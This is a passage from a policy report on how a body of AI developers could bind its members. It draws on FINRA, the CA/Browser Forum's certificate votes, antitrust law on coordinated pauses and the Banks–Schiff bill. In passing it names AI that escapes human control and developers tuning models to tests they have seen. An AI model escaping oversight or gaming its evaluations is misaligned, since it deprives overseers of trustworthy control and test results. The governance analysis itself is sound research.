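Even FINRA's fines depend on compulsory membership. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA could not sue a former member to collect a fine. Brokers that want to stay in business pay because FINRA will otherwise suspend or expel them, but those that have already left the industry may never pay. FINRA's access also doesn't guarantee that it will find a fraud. In 2009 a committee of its own board concluded that its examiners had missed several chances to uncover the financier Allen Stanford's fraud.

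### The limit that a court set in the Alpine case

FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, in 2022 for violating FINRA's rules and ordered it to stop, according to the National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024). FINRA later accused Alpine of defying the order thousands of times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it.

Alpine argued in court that if FINRA was private, it was using government power without enough government supervision, and that if it was part of the government, its officers had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

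On November 22, 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave Alpine a narrow victory. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits of the decision or the time to seek review had run out. The majority treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force Alpine to close its trading business. If the SEC later disagreed with FINRA, the damage could not be undone, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog.

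The 2–1 decision did not resolve Alpine's main constitutional challenges (Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024)). It also concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the judges were assessing which arguments were likely to succeed. Under the injunction, FINRA may still decide to expel Alpine, but the order cannot take effect until the SEC has reviewed it (Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024)).

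The ruling makes it hard to design an AI body that can expel a developer both quickly and effectively. A voluntary body could expel a developer without waiting for any agency, since Congress would not have given it the power that worried the court, but the developer could keep training models. If Congress made membership a condition of selling AI in the United States, expulsion would be a severe penalty, and a court would probably want a government agency to review it first. The developer might keep working for months during the review, unless the agency could order a temporary stop.

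### What an AI body would lack without a statute

Hassabis named FINRA as the model for his standards body, and a few days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. The government has not yet adopted such a proposal, so the planned Standards Authority would be structured like FINRA but lack its legal foundation.

Such a body could not make Meta or xAI join. It could obtain only the information its members had agreed to provide, and could collect a fine only through a contract or a deposit. No federal agency would approve its rules, so outsiders who objected to them would have nobody to appeal to. Its members could also cut its budget if it annoyed them, whereas a broker has to pay FINRA's fees to stay in business.

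Access to models is probably the most serious of these gaps. A Council on Foreign Relations article notes that outside testers currently see a model at the developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An examiner who must ask permission each time has an incentive to stay on good terms with the company. The article also compares industry funding of tests with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It recommends that AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment and infrastructure, and that neutral sources fund the people who define what counts as safe.

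A statute would not solve every problem, though. FINRA checks brokers' conduct against fairly settled rules about matters such as fees and record-keeping. There is no equally settled way to measure whether an AI model is dangerous, and a model may change after it has passed its tests, so compulsory tests could give the public unjustified confidence. The findings may also be too sensitive to publish. A test that shows how to break into a power grid would produce a national security secret, which FINRA's examinations have never done, and a body that held such findings from every developer would attract foreign spies.

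### Who decides which websites a browser trusts

The third body has almost no formal power. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a file called a certificate, which confirms that the site controls its address. The companies that issue these certificates compete for customers. Each browser maker keeps a list of the issuers it trusts, and its browser warns visitors away from websites whose certificates come from any other issuer.

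Certificate issuers, usually called certification authorities (CAs), and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Bylaws* state that the Forum is not a legal entity and has no regulatory power over its members. A rule needs the support of at least two thirds of the issuers that vote yes or no and a majority of the browser makers, so neither group can outvote the other, however many members it has.

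The Forum works mostly in public. A member that proposes a rule needs the support of two others. Members then discuss the proposal for at least seven days and have exactly seven more to vote. They vote on a mailing list that anyone can read. Most rules then go through a 30- or 60-day review in which members can declare patents that the rule would affect. At the start of in-person meetings, someone reads a statement forbidding discussion of prices, costs, customers or planned products.

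A dispute over how long certificates should last showed that the issuers' veto under this procedure gave them much less power over the rules than it seemed to.

### The failed vote of 2019 and Apple's decision

A certificate records facts that were true on the day it was issued. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the website's address has changed hands or that somebody has stolen the site's secret key. Short lifetimes also limit the damage from an issuer's mistakes. But a website must install a new certificate whenever the old one expires, which is tedious and error-prone when done by hand.

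In February 2017 the CA/Browser Forum voted on a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from about three years to about one. Only one issuer supported it and 24 opposed it, according to the security researcher Helme in *Ballot SC22*. The Forum settled for about two years. In 2019 Google tried again with a proposal for 398 days. Eleven issuers voted for it and 20 against, but it needed 21 issuers in favor. All seven members on the browser side voted for it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019).

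Entrust, one of the issuers that voted no, complained that nobody had provided a full security analysis to show the change was worthwhile. It also cited surveys of the people who would have to do the work. Among respondents who were customers of the issuer DigiCert, 81 percent opposed the change and 70 percent had no automatic way to replace certificates (Bailey, 2019, in *Ballot SC22*).

Five months later, Apple told the Forum's February 2020 meeting that it would apply the limit anyway. Its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from September 1 that lasted longer than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398-Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that an issuer that broke the rule also risked losing Apple's trust altogether. Few websites would buy a certificate that did not work on an iPhone, and a certificate has to satisfy the strictest browser, so Apple had set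 the rule for all browsers.

Some people who wanted shorter certificate lifetimes disliked Apple's method. Apple told the wider community several days after the meeting, in a short message by Clint Wilson (Wilson, 2020, in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). In the discussion that followed, one participant complained that Apple had left the press to rely on hearsay. Another found inconsistencies between the message, Apple's support article and its written policy about what would happen to an issuer that disobeyed. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would have preferred an agreement in the Forum, but said that "the ball is already rolling" and prepared to follow.

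In July 2020 the Forum voted on whether to add the limit to its own rules, along with other requirements that individual browser makers had already imposed. The table includes that vote and the vote five years later on a much shorter limit.

| Vote | Longest lifetime | Issuers: yes, no, abstained | Browser side: yes, no, abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
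| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019 voted yes ten months later (compare the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031*, 2020). A simpler explanation than a change of mind about security, though that may have happened, is that they had to obey the limit anyway and preferred a single set of rules. The Greek issuer HARICA voted yes but called the limit controversial and restated its commitment to decisions by consensus (HARICA's *VOTING BEGINS*, 2020). Cisco, which votes on the browser side, supported the limit but abstained because it worried about the precedent of adopting something the Forum had rejected (Purvis's *VOTING BEGINS*, 2020).

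### Why the 2025 vote passed

Apple then proposed a far larger cut in the maximum, from 398 days to 47, and no issuer voted against it. At least six of the issuers that had opposed 398 days in 2019 voted for 47.

Apple's proposal instead lowers the limit in stages between March 2026 and March 2029, and the Forum can change course if the early stages cause unexpected trouble (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Sectigo, a large issuer, endorsed it alongside Google and Mozilla. The proposal went through several versions that incorporated comments from issuers and their customers, and the final round of discussion lasted more than two months (Davidson, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, 2025). Software for replacing certificates automatically had also become more common. The first stage has taken effect, and since March 2026 SSL.com has issued certificates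 valid for at most 198 days (SSL.com, *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*).

But every issuer also remembered Apple's decision in 2020, which had made their veto nearly worthless. Google had been promoting a 90-day limit before Apple made its proposal, so issuers could expect much shorter lifetimes whatever they did, and by voting no they might have lost the chance to influence the timetable. Five issuers abstained, perhaps because they disliked the change but saw no point in opposing it. The long discussion gave issuers a reason to accept the result willingly. Better preparation and the threat of a limit imposed without their agreement probably both helped, but it is impossible to tell from the votes how much each contributed.

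### What happens to an issuer that loses trust

A browser maker can also punish a single issuer. In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had voted against the 398-day limit in 2019 and 2020, but Google did not give this as a reason.

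The penalty did limited harm to Entrust's existing customers. Certificates issued before the November deadline continued to work until they expired, so websites had time to find another supplier. Apple and Mozilla also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that month, according to DigiCert, a competitor that was advertising to Entrust's customers. In January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

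The Forum did not vote on any of this. Each browser maker decided for itself on its own date. Because the Forum did not expel Entrust, its members did not have to condemn a fellow member, and the browser makers' decisions looked less like a joint boycott, which can be illegal.

Nobody outside the browser makers had to approve the penalty either, which is a serious weakness. Google also issues certificates, so it competes with companies that it can remove from Chrome. An issuer that suspects an unfair motive has no equivalent of the SEC to review the decision. Entrust's incident reports were public, so others could at least judge whether Google's complaints were reasonable. An AI body that enforced its rules this way would need to make its evidence equally public or allow an independent appeal.

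### Secrecy, penalties and speed

| | INPO | FINRA | CA/Browser Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Reports and grades are secret, but chief executives see one another's grades | Examinations are confidential, while rules and most final penalties are public | Proposals, discussions and votes are public |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of insurance, or closure by the NRC | Expulsion from the industry | Browsers reject the issuer's new certificates |
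| Outside backing | The NRC and an insurer that the utilities own | A statute and the SEC | Browser makers, who each act alone |
| Speed | Reviews about every two years | The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a new rule | A rule can pass in about six weeks, and a browser maker can act faster |

How much secrecy each body needs depends largely on what its members have to reveal. INPO's reviewers want a shift supervisor to admit that he skipped a check, which he is unlikely to do in public. The Forum mostly discusses technical rules, and its members lose little when outsiders read their arguments. Openness also helps catch breaches. Issuers record their certificates in public logs, so anyone can notice one that lasts too long. During the 2020 discussion, Wayne Thayer, who was helping draft Mozilla's policy, said this would make violations of the new limit easy to detect.

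Quick detection matters even when the penalty is the loss of the entire business. In the earlier example of a limit on computing power, a member earned 6 a month by complying and 10 by cheating in secret. Suppose now that a member caught cheating is shut out of the industry and earns nothing afterwards. With a monthly discount factor of 0.7, complying is worth 20. If the others need two months to discover the breach, cheating is worth 17, and the member complies. If they need three months, cheating is worth 21.9, and even losing its business does not deter the member. To deter it, the penalty would also have to include the loss of a deposit of about 5.6, slightly less than a month's profit from complying.

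Public logs allow problems with certificates to be detected quickly. INPO's reviewers may take up to two years to find a badly run control room, but utilities do not expect to win a decisive victory in that time, so they give future payoffs much more weight than AI developers might. Neither industry has had to deal with a case like a hidden training run, where detection is slow and the developer gives future payoffs little weight.

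FINRA's procedures would be too slow for many decisions about AI. Two years after FINRA first sanctioned Alpine, the courts were still deciding when it could expel the firm. The leading AI developers are only months apart, so the lead could change several times during a review that long. The Forum can move much faster, but a shorter procedure does not always change behaviour sooner. The unpopular 2019 proposal failed and left a grievance. The 2025 version, which followed a longer discussion, gave websites four years to adapt and met no opposition.

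### How far AI developers resemble these industries

Like the utilities, frontier developers could all suffer from one company's accident. Both industries use complicated systems that an outside expert needs time to understand, and their staff may know about dangers long before anyone else. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had separate territories, and state regulators set their prices, so a company could teach its neighbour how to maintain a pump without losing customers to it. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw competition as an obstacle when it considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. AI developers would hesitate to admit a rival's engineers for two weeks, so their reviewers would have to come from outside rival companies.

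A reactor is also easy to find and cannot move abroad, and the NRC could already close one before INPO existed. No American agency can withdraw a comparable licence from a developer that trains a dangerous model. The government has used export controls against some models, but these controls do not set clear conditions that a developer must meet.

Like AI developers, brokers compete directly and could often profit by cheating their customers or hiding their risks. But FINRA can expel one of its thousands of members without much effect on the others. If a body of five developers expelled one, it would lose a fifth of its members and could no longer see what that company was doing, and the remaining four might have to race against it. They would therefore be reluctant to use the penalty, as Microsoft and OpenAI were when Microsoft tested a model without their joint board's approval.

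A voluntary international body might work without a statute, as the certificate industry does. Certificate issuers follow the industry's rules because a few companies that need trustworthy certificates can refuse to accept bad ones. For AI developers, the nearest equivalents to those companies are chip suppliers, cloud providers, large business customers and insurers. A cloud provider could refuse to run a model that had not passed a joint body's tests, much as Safari rejects certificates that are valid for too long.

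However, the largest cloud providers are less independent than the browser makers were in 2020. Google trains frontier models itself, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. If they refused to serve a developer, they might be protecting the public or their own investments. Several developers also own data centres and could train a model without a cloud provider. Even a strict cloud provider could control the sale of models more easily than their development.

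## Does competition law allow AI developers to bind one another?

If cloud providers agreed to refuse service to a developer that had failed a joint body's tests, the developer could sue them under American competition (antitrust) law. The same law may forbid developers from agreeing to slow down, though no court has decided whether they may agree to delay AI models for safety. It probably lets them warn one another about threats and write common safety tests.

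### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it applies only to agreements. Anthropic decided alone to delay its own model in November 2026, which section 1 does not forbid. If Anthropic and OpenAI had promised each other the same delay, that would have been an agreement, even if unwritten.

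Courts condemn some agreements outright, which lawyers call per se illegality. If two bakeries fix the price of bread, they have broken the law, and the judge will not hear evidence that the price was fair. The same usually applies to rivals who agree to divide up customers or limit their output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

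Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that a court could regard a coordinated pause as a limit on output and condemn it outright. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

A court might not condemn such an agreement outright, though. Felstead quotes the rule against output limits from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which American colleges had limited how many football games each could televise. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because it accepted that a sports league needs some agreements between rivals to exist, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers could argue that none of them can make AI safe alone, but their products, unlike football games, already exist without an agreement.

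A company that loses a private antitrust suit owes three times the damage, and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole sum. If customers proved that a joint six-week delay had cost them $1 billion, one developer might have to pay $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials decide not to.

This risk weakens a self-enforcing agreement even if nobody sues. In the earlier example of a limit on computing power, a member earned 6 a month by complying, 10 by cheating in secret and 2 in an open race. Suppose belonging to the agreement also costs each member 2 a month in legal fees and expected damages, whether it complies or cheats. With a detection lag of one month, the lowest discount factor at which members comply rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the cost is 4 a month, complying is worth no more than racing, so the agreement cannot hold.

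### Why a safety motive is not a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule that forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and called it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court did not need to decide whether competitive bidding was dangerous, because Congress had chosen competition and the rule of reason does not allow a defendant to argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

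The case for pacing is uncomfortably similar, because it rests on the claim that competition makes developers move too fast. Developers could point out that the engineers' rule covered every project, however simple, while a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to such a pause because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not the developers' customers. But a company's lawyers must advise it before any court has ruled, and may not want to risk years of litigation.

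### Why a body of rivals needs fair procedure

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on private wires to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him, gave no reasons and refused him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Cutting off a competitor together would normally be an illegal boycott. A federal statute required the exchange to police its members, but that duty could not justify a penalty without notice or a hearing. Having to state its reasons also makes it harder for an exchange to disguise an attack on a competitor as discipline.

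When a cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member without a hearing, the Court held in 1985 that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A joint body whose safety certificate large customers demanded might well meet that description. The certificate that gave the body power over its members would also give a court more reason to examine how the body used that power.

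*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the rules for writing a standard. A private association published a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopted as law. When it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would compete with steel ones, steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they were trying to influence legislation, which competitors may do together. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the companies had taken control of a private body's decision in which they had a financial interest.

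The planned Standards Authority could face a similar accusation if its three founders wrote a test that suited their own models. Using independent experts, recording reasons and leaving the final decision to others would help its defence. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected an oil-well equipment manufacturer's complaint about the American Petroleum Institute's delay in certifying its products, because buyers could still buy uncertified ones. Courts therefore most readily tolerate a joint body whose opinions people can ignore, but such a body has little power to bind its members.

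### Warnings, common tests and agreed delays

Sharing information about threats is usually the safest form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to violate it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* regards this as a useful model for AI companies that want to share vulnerabilities, incidents or defensive techniques. The 2014 statement would not cover a company that also told its rivals its next model's planned release date or price.

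Common tests carry more risk because whoever writes them can influence which products reach the market. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can affect when a competitor's model passes it. The risk is lower if the test produces a score and each developer decides separately how to respond, and higher if the members also promise not to release a model that fails.

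Agreements to delay carry the most legal risk, even when they concern research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. AI developers would say their case is different because they were delaying something dangerous rather than something that would have helped the public. Under the engineers' precedent, that argument might fail.

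### Coordinated pausing and its four versions

The most detailed plan for an agreed delay, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, predates the current debate by three years. It has five steps: testing, a pause by the developer whose model fails, a pause by the others, an investigation and a return to work. Besides pausing training, each developer delays the release of similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research. Meanwhile, the developer of the failed model isolates it, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.

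Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for failing the tests because pausing is so disruptive, but not so high that the tests miss a dangerous model. They don't specify the exact threshold or define what counts as a similar model.

The scheme has four versions, which Felstead compares by their legal exposure.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little, because each developer decides alone |
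| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | Highest, because a court may condemn it outright as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests several developers' models | Lower than for a collective agreement, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Largely none, because developers would be obeying the law |

In the auditor version, each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work. A court may still find that the developers had an agreement with one another. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five publishers to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. An auditor would have a better motive than Apple, but a court could still consider whether each developer signed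 because it knew the others would.

Even voluntary restraint can become legally risky if companies make it conditional on restraint by others. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The FTC has treated some public offers to competitors as illegal invitations to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how his company would raise prices if its rival cooperated. Anthropic's legal position is much stronger because it was taking part in a public policy debate, but its lawyers would probably still prefer that it not negotiate with competitors through published essays.

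Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also prove that the companies have an agreement. A developer can reduce its legal risk by removing these features, but it would then have no assurance that its rivals had stopped.

### Positions in Washington

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on cooperation between competitors. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally would not challenge a research partnership if at least three comparable independent research efforts remained outside it. A pause that included every frontier developer would not have met that condition, and this assurance did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but, according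 to aicentral, had not issued one by July. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

Officials have been more open to talks about safety than to a special exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested in September that existing law was flexible enough and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was more hostile, saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant that large companies were trying to keep out challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. That opinion still carries weight because he is also one of the heads of Trump's AI task force.

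The developers disagree publicly about whether they need a waiver from competition law. Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Within days, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company's talks with Anthropic and Google required no waiver. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that those talks seemed to be about safety in general rather than an agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei may both be right if existing law lets the companies discuss safety tests but they need a waiver to agree on limits to their pace. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

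### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced a bill on July 23, 2026. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) described it as a way for companies to share information about threats and coordinate their defences. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, explaining the danger and the scope of the restriction.

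The exemption covers listed security risks, including help with making weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and theft by hostile countries. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that create these dangers. Both of Amodei's reasons for pacing, recursive self-improvement and the July attack on Hugging Face, could plausibly qualify.

The companies would not need the Justice Department's approval and could begin the delay once they had given notice. But if somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve another purpose. A developer that is behind its rivals could find this hard to prove, since a pause would also give it time to catch up. The department could also ask a court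 to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps because it would let a hostile country's developers take the lead.

The bill would mainly help a joint body by removing the most obvious reason for a court to refuse to enforce a pacing contract. Members might then be able to sue one another over a breach or collect a forfeitable deposit. The bill does not mention such penalties, so a court would still have to decide whether the exemption covered them. According to a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), boycotts stay illegal. The bill expressly applies that limit only to its clause on sharing information, so there is some doubt about whether members could jointly refuse to deal with a company that ignored a pause.

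An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave officials more control. Representative Bob Latta submitted it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It required notice to the FTC as well, and companies would lose their protection if either agency found that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill drops notice to the FTC and leaves more of that decision to a court, which would make companies' protection more predictable.

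It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. In September Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Banks–Schiff bill had become part of the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The House passed its version of that bill on July 22, but the two chambers had not settled a final text by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption is not in the final text and Congress does not pass it separately, its supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

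### Routes that already exist

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned activity. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents a customer or a state from suing, and Just Security objects that both often take months. The agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer urgent requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and the Justice Department soon approved cooperation among medical suppliers. But those companies wanted to deliver more goods, which is much easier to approve than an agreement to produce less.

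The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government and later lose a suit, they owe only the actual damages instead of three times that amount. Joint work on safety tests could qualify, but a pause probably could not, because the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write standards, provided that they are open, balance different interests and offer an appeal. The amendment could protect the Standards Authority, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

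The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Officials could argue that dangerous AI threatens critical infrastructure, whose protection the act counts as national defence. But governments have mostly used these agreements to secure supplies, and using one to restrain production would invite a challenge.

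Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from competition law. In the 1930s, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price said that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the White House accord would therefore not protect developers that later agreed on a common pace.

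| Route | What it could protect | Main limit for an agreed pause |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | A specific plan | Does not stop suits by customers or states |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Does not cover limits on members' other research |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Cooperation that the government sponsors | Needs a defence purpose and the attorney general's finding |
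| Banks–Schiff bill | Information sharing and agreed delays | Not yet law, and companies must prove their purpose |

### The position in the European Union

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

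The EU treaty exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Shared safety research could meet these conditions more easily than an industry-wide pause. EU courts have also accepted some restrictive rules from professional bodies because the rules served a legitimate public aim, a more generous approach than the American court took in the engineers' case. But in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that an agreement whose object is to restrict competition cannot be justified this way. The EU can avoid the problem by imposing duties directly, as its AI Act already does by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks.

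### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful cooperation even when it is legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes this argument about joint testing, incident reports and pauses. Just Security blames antitrust fears for the lack of a coordinated response to foreign companies that copy American models. That evidence is mixed, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were exchanging information about such copying by April 2026. It also reveals little about pausing, because developers have strong commercial reasons not to pause regardless of the law.

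Opponents of an exemption say existing law already permits honest safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, takes this view, and Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, has said existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Others, including Gomez of Cohere, fear that an exemption would let the largest companies write rules for everyone else.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Some thought courts could handle safety cooperation under the rule of reason, but another replied that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably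 prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so their answers don't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

Opponents of an exemption make a persuasive case that existing law already allows developers to share warnings, and probably that it allows common tests. They have not shown that it allows a pause with inspections and penalties, and guidance could not protect such a pause from lawsuits because it does not bind private plaintiffs. Some opponents would welcome that limit, since they don't want competitors to decide how fast a technology develops and would prefer regulation. Felstead also thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring every developer to stop at a dangerous threshold, though he considers one unlikely soon. An exemption is therefore mainly useful as a temporary measure,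 and a firm expiry date would make it harder for incumbents to turn it into a permanent privilege.

### Private talks and legal records

Leaders who want to negotiate candidly have reasons to avoid taking notes, but their lawyers may need notes to defend them. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, companies would have to prove why they had agreed to a delay. If five chief executives agreed to it over dinner without notes, they would have little evidence except their own testimony.

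A court could still find that the five executives had an agreement even if they kept no record of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar conduct by competitors is not enough by itself to support a claim of conspiracy. But a plaintiff would have a much stronger case if the executives dined together on Monday and all announced pauses on Friday. Notes showing that each had already decided independently could help their defense. Destroying notes once they expected a lawsuit could hurt it, and might be a crime.

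A full record also carries legal risks. Suppose an executive says that a three-month pause would cost his company $2 billion and asks for a larger allowance of computing power afterwards. His rivals need to know this to find terms he can accept, and durable cartels often relied on that sort of compensation. In court, the remark could look like evidence that the companies were dividing up the market. The bill's information-sharing clause also does not protect exchanges of price or cost information.

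The bill would keep notices to the Justice Department out of public records, which might encourage companies to describe a danger frankly. It would not stop a court from ordering the companies to hand over their own minutes. Because the notices would not be public, a competitor such as Cohere might not learn from them that its largest rivals had agreed to a delay, and so might be unable to object in time.

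Under the Defense Production Act, by contrast, federal officials would attend the meetings where developers drew up an agreement, and somebody would have to keep a full transcript. The transcript would help honest participants defend themselves, but it could also make them less candid, as publishing transcripts did at the Federal Reserve.

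## What design would let a board of AI developers bind its members?

A board is most likely to bind AI developers if the developers' leaders agree on a few precise rules, outsiders apply those rules, and every member would lose something valuable by disobeying. Published proposals cover most of these parts but differ on who could stop a model, and nobody has tried any of them.

### The published designs

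In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the standards body classify models by their benchmark scores, so that start-ups and universities whose models score below a threshold would be exempt. The body would revise its tests roughly every three months. It would eventually add secret ones, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown, but Hassabis does not explain who would order one or what would happen to a developer that refused.

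Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think choosing FINRA as a model was the easy part. They would give the jobs of defining what counts as safe, building shared test equipment and testing the models to separate organisations with separate budgets. Companies would promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that none could quietly withdraw either. This design would make it harder for a company to buy influence over a standard, but more organisations would have to cooperate before anything happened.

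In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and auditors to a federal regulator. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left almost every federal agency under the president's control, so the president could fire the head of an AI regulator for displeasing him. Gadinis would instead copy accounting, whose professional associations set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The committee was a club for 25 years and changed after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

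Governments played a larger part in that history than Gadinis's argument suggests. The accountants' club became independent because a regulator withheld something the club wanted, and companies follow the standards largely because their governments require them to.

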